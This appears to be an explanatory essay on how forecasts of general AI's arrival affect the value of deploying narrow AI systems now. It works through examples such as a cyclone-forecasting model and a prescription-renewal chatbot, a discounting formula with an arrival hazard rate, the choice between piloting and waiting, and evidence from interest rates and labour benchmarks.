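# How the timing of general AI affects the value of deploying narrow AI first

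## What narrow AI, general AI and the window between them are

Narrow AI does one task or works in one domain, such as forecasting storms or transcribing speech. General AI (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) would be able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. Companies and public bodies pay for a narrow system mostly at the start and recover the cost over years of use. General AI could cut those years short by doing the same job better or more cheaply. Anyone who decides whether to build, buy, fund or license a narrow system therefore relies on some view of when general AI will arrive, even if that view is only that they can ignore the question.

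### Two narrow systems

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek distinguishes narrow AI, which performs one task or a small range of them, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match human intelligence across all cognitive tasks. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), a practical sign that a system is narrow is that people usually have to reprogram or reconfigure it before it works well again if the context changes even a little.

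A weather model is among the narrowest kinds of AI. Google DeepMind trained its WeatherNext Cyclones model on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms, according to *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (Google DeepMind, 2026). From the current state of the atmosphere, the model predicts a tropical cyclone's path, strength and wind structure up to 15 days ahead. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. One run takes less than a minute, so forecasters can look at 1,000 possible outcomes for a single storm and see how likely the rare, dangerous ones are. The model works from patterns in past storms and atmospheric data rather than from the equations of atmospheric physics (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026). It cannot summarise a contract, because it has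 no way to take in the request.

Doctronic, a health technology company, runs an AI chatbot that is kept narrow by state rules rather than by its underlying technology. Chatbots of this sort are built on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can converse on almost any subject. Doctronic's chatbot renews prescriptions in Utah, where it launched in January 2026 under a scheme that lets state officials waive laws for promising technology. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the patient confirms their identity, and the chatbot asks about their medicines and medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then either renews the prescription or passes the patient to a doctor. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the chatbot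 may renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not issue new ones, handle controlled substances or change a treatment plan. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says that about 190 drugs are eligible, excluding injectables and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

People can change limits like these without training a new model. In the same memorandum, the office proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. Doctronic's co-founder told the Associated Press that he hopes to use the system for other routine work, such as ordering tests and analysing the results.

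### Why the line has blurred

Cases like Doctronic's hardly arose until a few years ago because, as Korinek notes, all AI systems were narrow. Large language models changed that, and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made the change plain to the public. One model could now draft letters, write code and answer medical questions, and a company could turn it into a specialised product by restricting what it did. The International AI Safety Report 2026 calls such models "general-purpose AI". Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* explains the term as systems that perform a wide range of tasks and that people can adapt to particular applications.

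Researchers have proposed several ways to revise the distinction between narrow and general AI. A Google DeepMind framework by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues classifies systems as "narrow" or "general" and grades their performance separately. It classifies AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, as a narrow system at the "virtuoso" level. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" category between narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) goes further and treats generality as a matter of degree, with five levels. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the older scheme makes generality an either-or property.

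The graded view describes the technology better, but the job matters more than the model for deployment decisions, because buyers and regulators pay for testing, approval, installation and training job by job. From here on, narrow AI means a system built, tuned or approved for one task or domain, including a product that confines a general model to one job. WeatherNext Cyclones and Doctronic's chatbot both qualify. The general-purpose models on sale today are neither narrow nor general AI in this sense, although many narrow products run on them.

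### When general AI counts as existing

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and reports that Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work. People have never agreed on what it means, which matters for anyone predicting when AGI will arrive.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten equally weighted areas and test each separately. In October 2025 they gave GPT-5, then a leading model, 57 percent overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. They warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90 percent overall and still have a kind of amnesia if it couldn't store such memories. *Definitional alignment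 before capability alignment* (2026) also finds that the systems of 2024 and 2025 fell short, because the standard requires parity across the whole range of cognitive abilities and theirs were uneven.

Other measures of general AI would give different arrival dates. Burnell and colleagues compare systems with a sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, across ten mental faculties. A system could beat the median adult on all ten well before it reached the 99th percentile on all ten, and a forecaster could reasonably use either threshold to define general AI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not itself general, so it rejects comparison with humans and favors measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

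The choice of definition also affects what general AI could replace. A system that only just met the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues might not replace WeatherNext, because no well-educated adult can compute a cyclone's track the way WeatherNext does. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they measure cognitive abilities, not specialised know-how of economic value. Prescription renewal is much closer to what an educated adult can learn to do.

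### Four dates and the window

Four dates set how long a narrow system has to earn its value:

- On the **working date**, the system does its task to the required standard in tests.
- On the **use date**, people begin to rely on it in ordinary work.
- On the **arrival date**, general AI exists somewhere, most likely inside a laboratory.
- On the **spread date**, general AI is in wide use across firms, institutions and daily life.

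The *deployment lag* is the time from the working date to the use date. The *window* runs from the use date until general AI displaces the narrow system. A *timeline* is a forecast of the arrival date. A careful timeline gives probabilities over a range of years (say, a 20 percent chance by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033) instead of a single year. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life. For general AI, it takes place between the arrival date and the spread date.

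*Takeoff* is the period from general AI to far more capable systems and large effects on the world, and a fast takeoff is a short one. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one way a fast takeoff could happen, in which an AI does all AI research and development without human input and so produces markedly better systems. Takeoff and diffusion can happen at different speeds. For example, a laboratory's systems could improve very quickly while most clinics still used software they had bought years before.

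All of these dates are less clear in practice than in their definitions. Doctronic's chatbot has handled real requests since January 2026, but in July doctors were still reviewing every renewal. If the aim is to save doctors' time, the use date is arguably later, when renewals start going out without that review. The use date is fairly clear for the Google model, which the US National Hurricane Center began using in its official forecasts in 2025, although forecasters blend it with other models and still decide what to tell the public. The arrival and spread dates can also be far apart. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "replacement AI", which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people, and they add that their AGI score does not directly predict economic diffusion.

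In an invented example, a city buys a system that checks building plans against the local code. The system passes its tests on 1 March 2027. The deployment lag is 18 months, which covers purchasing, legal review, a link to the permit database and staff training, so inspectors start to rely on the system on 1 September 2028. A laboratory completes general AI on 1 September 2031, and wide use takes another five years. The window is three years if the city can replace the system as soon as general AI exists, and eight years if it has to wait until general AI is in wide use.

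| Case | Use date | Arrival date | Spread date | Window if it closes at arrival | Window if it closes at spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Sept 2028 | Sept 2031 | Sept 2036 | 3 years | 8 years |
| Lag one year longer | Sept 2029 | Sept 2031 | Sept 2036 | 2 years | 7 years |
| General AI two years sooner | Sept 2028 | Sept 2029 | Sept 2034 | 1 year | 6 years |
| General AI before the use date | Sept 2028 | March 2028 | March 2033 | none | 4.5 years |
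| Diffusion in one year | Sept 2028 | Sept 2031 | Sept 2032 | 3 years | 4 years |

In the original case, the choice of closing date alone changes the window by five years, more than any change to the lag or the timeline in the table. It can even make the window longer for someone who expects general AI sooner. Someone who expects general AI in 2029 and slow diffusion gives the city's system six years, while someone who expects it in 2031 and very fast diffusion gives it four.

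The right closing date for the window depends on the job. Hurricane forecasters already compare many models and adopt the good ones, and the Google model was among the best within its first season, so they might add a better general system to their blend soon after it exists. But state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, and Utah's agreement covers Doctronic's system specifically, so a general AI that could renew prescriptions perfectly would still need permission. "Wide use" is also an average over the economy, and a given clinic or permit office may switch years before or after it. The window could also close before general AI arrives, if a better narrow system or a general-purpose model well short of AGI displaces the city's software first.

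### Three kinds of value

A longer window is worth more, but how much more depends on whose gain is counted. *Return to the owner* is the income or savings that the organisation paying for the system gets from it, minus its costs. *Benefit to the public* is what everyone else gains. A system can produce much of one and little of the other. Google DeepMind has released the code and weights of its cyclone model for anyone to use, so much of the gain goes to weather agencies and people in the path of storms. In 2025 the model helped the Hurricane Center forecast Hurricane Melissa's rapid strengthening and landfall in Jamaica, which gave emergency teams time to prepare.

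The public benefit in Utah is still largely unproven. The state's AI office expects that the chatbot could cut a wait of weeks or months to minutes for eligible patients. It also cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed, but that estimate doesn't measure the pilot's effect on the problem. About three months after the launch, the office reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit.

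*Transition value* is what a narrow deployment adds to the chance that the arrival of general AI goes well. A tool that finds and repairs security flaws before more capable attackers can exploit them would have transition value. Utah's pilot may have a little too. The office recommended continuing the pilot partly for its data, which the office expects to inform later state and federal policy on AI in health care. Officials who have learned to supervise a prescribing chatbot may also be better prepared when a company asks to let general AI do the same work.

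A short window affects each kind of value differently. The owner pays first and earns later, so a system that needs three years to cover its costs makes a loss if it gets only two. The public loses the later years of benefit but keeps the earlier ones, such as the benefit of an evacuation in 2029. Transition value depends on the system taking effect before general AI arrives. A short window can leave too little time for that, though it can also make each month of useful preparation more valuable. The window for transition value therefore ends at the arrival date, even where the window for the other two ends at the spread date. For example, the city's system could have eight years to save money but only three to prepare people for general AI.

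### Where the views differ

Most disagreement about whether to deploy narrow AI first comes down to four questions:

1. When does general AI arrive? An earlier date shortens the window, by how much depending on how fast general AI then spreads.
2. How long is the deployment lag? Each month of delay before the use date is a month off the window, and with a long enough lag the window never opens.
3. How large is the *residual share*, the fraction of a narrow system's yearly benefit that continues after general AI arrives? If the city's software saves $1 million a year before that date and $300,000 a year after it, the residual share is 30 percent. At 100 percent the arrival date would make no difference to the savings.
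4. How much transition value does the deployment have? With enough of it, a system could be worth building even if it never paid for itself.

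## How an uncertain end date changes what a deployment is worth

A short formula combines the arrival date, the deployment lag and the residual share, which largely determine what a narrow system earns for its owner. The formula assigns probabilities to possible arrival dates because buyers today don't know when general AI will come. It also applies to public benefits that can be valued in money. It does not cover transition value, because the value of preparing for general AI does not come as a steady yearly sum.

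### The formula

Suppose an organisation pays C today for a narrow AI system. L years later, the system starts to yield a benefit of b a year, which lasts until general AI arrives. A benefit t years away is worth less today for two reasons. First, money received today could earn interest in the meantime, so at a discount rate of r, a dollar in year t is worth e^(−rt) dollars now. Second, general AI may have arrived by then, in which case there is no benefit.

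The *hazard rate*, h, is the yearly rate at which general AI arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. If h is constant, the chance that general AI has still not arrived after t years is e^(−ht). That chance falls to one half after ln(2)/h years, or about 0.693/h, so a median arrival date ten years away means a hazard rate of about 6.9 percent a year.

On average, then, the benefit in year t is worth b × e^(−rt) × e^(−ht) today. Adding this up from year L onwards and subtracting the cost gives the value of the deployment:

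V = b × e^(−(r+h)L) / (r+h) − C

The hazard rate and the discount rate affect a deployment's value only through their sum, so the chance that general AI arrives has the same effect as a higher discount rate. An owner with a 5 percent discount rate and a median estimate of ten years until general AI should value the system as if general AI would never arrive and the discount rate were almost 12 percent a year.

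Some systems would keep part of their use after general AI arrives. With a residual share of f, the formula gains another term:

f × b × [e^(−rL)/r − e^(−(r+h)L)/(r+h)]

The expression in brackets is the value of a dollar a year forever, minus the value of a dollar a year that stops when general AI arrives. The difference is the value of a dollar a year that starts when general AI arrives, or at the use date if that is later.

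### A worked example

The table shows the value, in millions of dollars, of a system that costs $30 million and yields $10 million a year, at a discount rate of 5 percent. The formula assumes the system runs forever unless general AI stops it. This overstates the value of most software, so the last column assumes the system is retired after ten years of use.

| When general AI arrives | Lag | Residual share | Value, no limit on use | Value, ten years of use |
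|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median 3 years away | 2 years | none | −9.7 | −10.9 |
| Median 3 years away | 6 months | none | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| Median 3 years away | 2 years | 30% | +38.5 | +4.7 |
| Median 10 years away | 2 years | none | +36.0 | +16.0 |
| Median 25 years away | 2 years | none | +80.1 | +29.5 |
| Equal belief in the 3- and 25-year cases | 2 years | none | +35.2 | +9.3 |
| Median 7.3 years away, constant hazard | 2 years | none | +21.8 | +9.6 |
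| Never | 2 years | none | +151.0 | +41.2 |

With a two-year lag, no residual share and no limit on use, the system breaks even on average when the median arrival date for general AI is about 4.2 years away, but deploying it still carries a good deal of risk. At a three-year median, there is a 37 percent chance that general AI arrives before anyone has used the system, and only a 31 percent chance that the system runs for the three years it needs to recover its cost before interest. At a ten-year median, the chance that it runs that long is 71 percent.

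A shorter lag makes the largest proportional difference for people who expect general AI soon. Cutting the lag from two years to six months raises the value of the benefits by about half if the median estimate for general AI's arrival is three years away, and by about an eighth if it is 25 years away.

The residual share has an even larger effect, but much of it depends on the distant future. At a three-year median, a system that runs forever breaks even with a residual share of only 6 percent, while one retired after ten years needs about 21 percent. Anyone who defends a narrow project because it will stay useful after general AI should therefore say how useful it will be and for how long. The 30 percent in the table is an assumption, and the true figure will vary from job to job.

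### What a constant hazard leaves out

With a constant hazard rate, general AI is equally likely to arrive in any year that begins without it. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) instead models arrival as the last of several technical breakthroughs, whose number and difficulty are uncertain. Under that assumption, the hazard rate usually starts low, because several breakthroughs are unlikely to come at once, and rises later.

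The shape of the forecast can matter as much as its median. If general AI were certain to arrive in exactly three years, the system in the example would lose $21.2 million instead of $9.7 million, because it would have no chance of staying in use longer. If general AI were certain to arrive in exactly 25 years, the system would gain $93.7 million instead of $80.1 million, because no early arrival could shorten its use.

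A constant hazard rate also leaves out uncertainty about the rate itself. Someone who gives equal weight to the three-year and 25-year cases has a median of about 7.3 years until general AI arrives. They would value the system at $35.2 million, compared with $21.8 million under a constant hazard rate with the same median. The difference comes from the slow case, in which the system may run for decades. If five years pass without general AI, this person's weight on the fast case falls from 50 to 27 percent, so their estimate of the hazard rate falls over time.

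However, broad uncertainty raises the value only of long-lasting systems. With ten years of use, the mixed forecast gives a slightly lower value than the constant hazard ($9.3 million against $9.6 million). It also gives a lower chance of recovering the cost before interest (59 percent against 62 percent). An owner who can't afford a loss may therefore prefer the forecast with the lower average value.

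The formula also assumes that the system stops earning as soon as general AI arrives. If general AI instead took five years after arriving to displace the system, the $9.7 million loss at a three-year median would become a $22.9 million gain. To account for the chance that a less capable AI displaces the system first, an owner can add the yearly risk of that to h.

### Waiting for more information

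So far the choice has been between deploying now and never deploying, but an organisation can also wait. The *option value of waiting* is what it gains by postponing a commitment until it knows more.

Suppose the organisation that considers the 3- and 25-year cases equally likely could find out in a year which was right. It would then deploy only in the slow case. Averaged over both cases, that plan is worth $37.1 million today, compared with $35.2 million for deploying at once. If the answer took two years, the plan would be worth only $34.3 million. Waiting is therefore better than deploying at once only if the answer comes within about 20 months, even when the answer is certain. The limit rises to nearly six years if the system lasts for ten years of use, because waiting then mostly postpones those ten years rather than shortening them. Real evidence about timelines is much less clear,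 which makes waiting for it less attractive.

Economists studied this kind of delay long before the current concern with general AI. Nathan Rosenberg argued in a 1976 article, reprinted as *On technological expectations* (1983), that firms' expectations about future innovation strongly affect whether they adopt technology already on sale. It makes sense for a firm to refuse a profitable machine if it expects a much better one soon, though the refusal may look irrational to an observer who assumes that technology will stand still.

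*Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology* (Balcer and Lippman, 1984) formally models how a firm adopts technology when it expects improvements. The firm knows exactly what the current technology is worth but not when a better version will appear, as *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) explains. In this model, news of a discovery can delay adoption of the current version, even though nothing about that version has changed.

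*The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (Weiss, 1994) found some evidence that firms behave as Rosenberg argued. According to Hoppe, the study used data from makers of printed circuit boards that were deciding whether to adopt a new production process, and uncertainty about technological progress discouraged them from adopting the version available. Hoppe also describes the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking that dates from 1949. The first major American producer to adopt it waited until 1964. One later model suggests that firms may have held back until the technology had matured.

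Competition can instead lead firms to adopt earlier. If the first adopter gains an advantage, each firm has a reason to move slightly before its rivals, and adoption can come sooner than any of them would like. Hoppe cites evidence from American newspapers in the 1960s. Where one of two local papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt offset presses. But in studies of 50 product markets that Hoppe reviews, almost half of the pioneers failed.

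### Deploy, pilot or wait

A pilot lets an organisation learn without committing to a full system. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares piloting with waiting and full deployment in a model of firms that buy AI. The model's numbers are illustrative, not estimates from real firms. Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI and enterprise software, and discloses that the firm may hold investments that the paper's themes could affect.

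The model has two periods. A firm's earnings from AI in each period equal its capability (clean data, trained staff, knowledge of its workflow) multiplied by the quality of the AI it uses. The quality of the best AI on the market, which Tewari calls the frontier, is 1 in the first period and uncertain in the second. The firm starts with a capability of 0.8, and full deployment costs 2.

A firm that deploys now pays the cost of 2, earns 0.8 immediately and raises its capability to 1.0 by running the system. But the installed system may absorb only part of later model improvement without being rebuilt. The fraction it can absorb is called *upgrade capture*. If the frontier rises from 1 to 1.8 and upgrade capture is 20 percent, the installed system works as if the frontier were 1.16.

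A firm that runs a pilot pays 0.12 and earns nothing at first, but raises its capability to 1.2. In the next period, it sees how good AI has become and pays for full deployment only if deployment would be profitable. A firm that waits has the same choice later, but it hasn't paid for the pilot or learned from it.

| Expected frontier | Upgrade capture | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
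| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

When the expected frontier is 1.8, the firm's best choice depends on upgrade capture. It should run a pilot if upgrade capture is 20 percent and deploy now if it is 80 percent. Waiting is worth little because, without what it would learn from a pilot, the firm would deploy later only if the frontier passed 2.5, compared with 1.67 after a pilot.

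Faster progress can make a firm commit later, which Tewari calls the "AI waiting paradox". When the expected frontier rises from 1.8 to 2.4 and upgrade capture stays at 20 percent, the value of deploying now rises by 0.114 and the value of the pilot rises by 0.609. The installed system absorbs only a fifth of the improvement, whereas a firm that has held back can buy all of it. In these examples, the upgrade capture needed to justify deploying now rises from about 48 percent to about 73 percent. A system with large immediate savings, or one that can easily take a better model, may still be worth deploying at once.

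For a narrow system that general AI may displace, upgrade capture affects when the window ends as well as the yearly benefit. If a company can replace the language model inside a narrow product while keeping the product's database links, tests and approvals, the product may outlast several generations of language models. Part of it may even stay in use after general AI arrives, which would raise its residual share. Tewari notes that systems designed for easy upgrades can be slower, more expensive and more complex, but those drawbacks are not included in the model.

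The case for piloting also depends on whether what the firm learns stays useful. In Tewari's model, better AI always makes a firm's own capability more valuable, because the model multiplies the two. This assumption is plausible for a somewhat better language model, which still needs clean data and staff who know how to check its work. General AI might organise the data and work out the procedures itself. The learning from a pilot would then be worth much less, except on matters that general AI could not settle alone, such as who is legally responsible for an error. Tewari's model also has only two periods and leaves out strategic competition, so it cannot show how long a firm should keep running pilots.

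### Interest rates

The examples so far keep the discount rate fixed, but expectations of general AI might change it too. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that expecting "transformative AI" would raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. They define transformative AI as AI that either raises world economic growth above 30 percent a year or causes human extinction. General AI might do neither, at least for some years.

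People who expect to be much richer in the future, or to be dead, have less reason to save now. When people save less, borrowers have to pay higher interest. In the simplest textbook model, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus the growth rate multiplied by a number that reflects how strongly they prefer steady consumption. If impatience is 1 percent and that number is 1, growth of 2 percent implies a rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies a rate of 31 percent. Using inflation-linked bonds and forecasts of inflation from 89 countries, Chow and colleagues find that higher expected growth has been associated with higher long-term real rates.

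A higher discount rate reduces value most for projects that pay off slowly. In the worked example, raising the rate from 5 to 10 percent cuts the system's value from $36.0 million to $12.1 million at a ten-year median. If the system has no residual share, adding a percentage point to the discount rate lowers its value exactly as much as adding a point to the hazard rate. A residual share protects against the hazard rate but not the discount rate. At a three-year median with a 30 percent share, the same rise in the discount rate cuts the value from $38.5 million to $5.5 million. An owner who uses a market rate that already reflects the risk of extinction should not count that risk again in the hazard rate, h.

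Competition for wealth could push interest rates up further. Maresca's 2025 paper assumes that AI will take over human labour and that households that are richer when it arrives will control more of it. Households therefore want to build up capital before then, and they demand high interest to lend it. If control is proportional to wealth, one-year rates in the model rise to between 10 and 16 percent, depending on the timeline, compared with about 3 percent without the competition. Households in the model also save about 80 percent of output at first, which Maresca concedes is extreme.

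A year later Maresca showed that the effect could go the other way. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent. A government that borrows at the safe rate could then fund slow narrow AI projects cheaply, while a company raising money from shareholders could find them harder to justify than before.

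Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also propose using interest rates to infer when investors expect transformative AI. In their original post of January 2023, they argued that because real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. Halperin made a similar point in March 2026 in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*. The 30-year real rate was then 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years, but far below what it would be if investors confidently expected 30 percent growth. Halperin added that an expectation of 5 percent growth would be hard to detect this way. Low rates are therefore weak evidence against general AI that arrives soon and spreads slowly.

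One objection is that growth may not reduce the wish to save. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that "economic growth" can mean different things. If growth brings new kinds of goods, such as new treatments, people may want to save for them.

Bond prices around AI releases also fit the simple theory poorly. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading laboratories released major models. Long-term yields, the returns to buyers of the bonds, fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases after which the median forecast date for general AI on the Metaculus website moved earlier. But according to Andrews and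 Farboodi, Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of models whose weights anyone could download.

Under the standard theory, falling yields mean that investors came to expect less growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, but there are other explanations. Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would raise tax revenue and make government debt safer, so good news about AI could lower yields. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of this in the price of insurance against a US default. They also mention an older result by the economist Raj Chetty, in which good news about future productivity leads firms to postpone irreversible investments, and the lower demand for funds reduces interest rates. Many firms facing Tewari's waiting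 paradox at once could produce that effect.

The level of rates is just as hard to interpret, because rates can rise even if investors have no view on when general AI will arrive. The US ten-year real yield was 2.91 percent on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) links real borrowing costs at their highest in more than a decade to the large amounts of debt that AI companies and governments have been selling. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026) finds that spending on data centres pushes rates up, although weaker investment in housing offsets this for now.

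The cause of the higher rate matters to a forecaster, but an organisation that borrows to deploy a narrow system pays that rate whatever the cause. In the worked example with a ten-year median, raising the discount rate by one percentage point lowers the system's value from $36.0 million to $29.7 million.

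## The view that general AI will overtake narrow systems before they pay off

With a three-year median and a two-year lag, the system in the worked example loses money. Some people who expect general AI soon think many ambitious AI projects are in that position now, partly because they also expect general AI to be much easier to install than the systems it replaces.

### Why the replacement could arrive first

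Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in June 2024 in one paragraph of *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to become a "drop-in remote worker" that would join a company like a new employee, message colleagues, use the company's software and work alone for weeks to finish a project. Earlier models would need "tons of schlep", the tedious work of changing workflows and building infrastructure around a model. Companies might still be doing that work when the drop-in worker arrived. Much of the economic gain would then come in a jump, which he likened to a sonic boom.

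The argument has three premises:

1. Models that fall short of general AI take a lot of work to integrate.
2. A drop-in worker takes little.
3. The drop-in worker arrives before companies have finished integrating its predecessors.

Aschenbrenner thought gaps in 2024's models were holding back many commercial uses. He compared GPT-4 to a smart new hire five minutes into the job, who has not read the company's documents or met the team. The model could do only a few minutes' worth of thinking on a problem, and it could barely use a computer. Companies that wanted more from it had to fill these gaps with their own software and staff.

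Models should become easy to install once developers close those gaps. A model that can take in very large amounts of text could learn a job by reading. If it could also use millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), rather than hundreds, on one problem, it would do the equivalent of months of human thought. A model that operates a computer as people do can use the same screens as the staff, so engineers don't have to connect it to each program separately.

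Aschenbrenner estimated the date by extrapolating growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms. He expected these to increase the effective computing power behind the best models about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, and he called general AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He said the error bars were large, because developers could run out of training data or fail to get beyond expert chatbots.

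The time it takes to install general AI can matter as much as when it arrives. Suppose a narrow system takes 18 months to integrate and then needs 36 months of savings to cover its cost, and a drop-in worker is three years away. If the drop-in worker takes three months to install, the narrow system produces only 21 months of savings before it is replaced. If the drop-in worker also takes 18 months, the narrow system produces all 36. Someone can therefore accept Aschenbrenner's date and still reject the conclusion that general AI will overtake narrow systems before they pay off.

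Aschenbrenner's argument is also about jobs that people can do remotely, and he accepted that regulation or social choice could slow the use of AI in medicine and law. His argument applies well to software that drafts reports or prepares accounts, but less well to regulated work such as Doctronic's prescription renewals.

### When AI speeds up AI research

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which it becomes very hard for a company to keep up by upgrading as each new model appears. In this scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its models to do AI research, which produces better models that do the research even faster.

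They measure this with a multiplier on algorithmic progress. At a multiplier of 1.5, the company's algorithms improve as much in one week as they would have in a week and a half without AI. Algorithms account for about half of overall progress in the scenario. The rest comes from growth in computing power, which doesn't speed up, so a tenfold multiplier makes overall progress only about five times faster. The last column below gives the overall speedup for the other dates, calculated the same way.

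| Date in the scenario | Multiplier on algorithmic progress | Time to make a year's ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | about 10 months |
| January 2027 | 3 | 6 months |
| March 2027 | 4 | about 5 months |
| June 2027 | 10 | about 2 months |
| September 2027 | 50 | about 2 weeks |

At the June 2027 pace, about eight years of ordinary progress would happen during an 18-month deployment. The pace could not last that long, since Kokotajlo and colleagues expect research to run into diminishing returns and eventually hard limits. But a few months at that pace would be enough to make a half-finished project obsolete.

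Buyers would see less of this than the table suggests, because OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself. It releases one model in early 2026, a cheaper version late that year, and then nothing comparable until July 2027, when it sells a cheap system that outperforms its own typical employee. To buyers, faster research would look like a long wait followed by a very large improvement. A firm that began an 18-month project in February 2026 would finish it in August 2027, a month after OpenBrain started selling the system that displaces it.

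Some details of the scenario fit poorly with the premise that a drop-in worker takes little effort to install. Consultants who integrate AI into businesses do very well in the same month in 2027, and procurement rules slow the US Department of Defense's use of OpenBrain's models in late 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues said that 2027 was their single most likely year for general AI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

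Some evidence now suggests that AI is speeding up AI research. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025. METR attributed most of this acceleration, with some uncertainty, to AI itself. *AI 2027* estimates that doubling overall progress would take a multiplier of about 3, so the early stages of its scenario look roughly on schedule. The much higher multipliers later in the scenario are still a forecast. Williams is sceptical of them, but thinks the best sceptical arguments cast doubt on the speed and scale of the change rather than its direction.

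### What it would mean for a deployment budget

Someone who accepts all this should prefer projects that pay back in months. If the median time to general AI is three years, a system that enters use after three months and covers its cost in six more has an 84 percent chance of paying back before general AI arrives. The system in the worked example, with its two-year lag and three-year payback, had a 31 percent chance. A cheap project that saves a little immediately can be a better investment than an ambitious one that would save far more from 2029.

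It also makes sense to spend little on working around a model's current weaknesses. Aschenbrenner pointed out that GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens at once, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in more than a million by 2024. A law firm that had paid engineers to split long contracts into pieces small enough for GPT-3 would have had much less use for that work by then. Paying to record how the firm's lawyers judge a contract would have been safer, since any later model could use the record.

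Long projects then need some other justification, and the main one is transition value.

Funding only quick projects, as this advice recommends, is expensive if general AI arrives late. A company that did so would have turned down the slow project in the worked example, which was worth $80.1 million at a 25-year median.

### How close models are to a drop-in worker

The Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can complete whole freelance jobs, is probably the best measure of progress towards a drop-in worker. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built it from work that professionals had already done, mostly through the freelance marketplace Upwork. The 240 projects include animated advertisements, architectural plans, product designs and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. Half of the projects took the professional more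 than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

An AI agent gets the brief and the files and has to produce the finished work. Three human evaluators then compare the two versions of each project and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. Many failures were crude, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by July 2026. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, compared with 17.9 percent for Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

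Better models explain only part of the rise. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Still, one update to the Fable model more than doubled the rate. The new version was also up to 30 percent faster and cost less, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A company that had spent the summer building a specialised design product around Fable 5 would have had good reason to worry.

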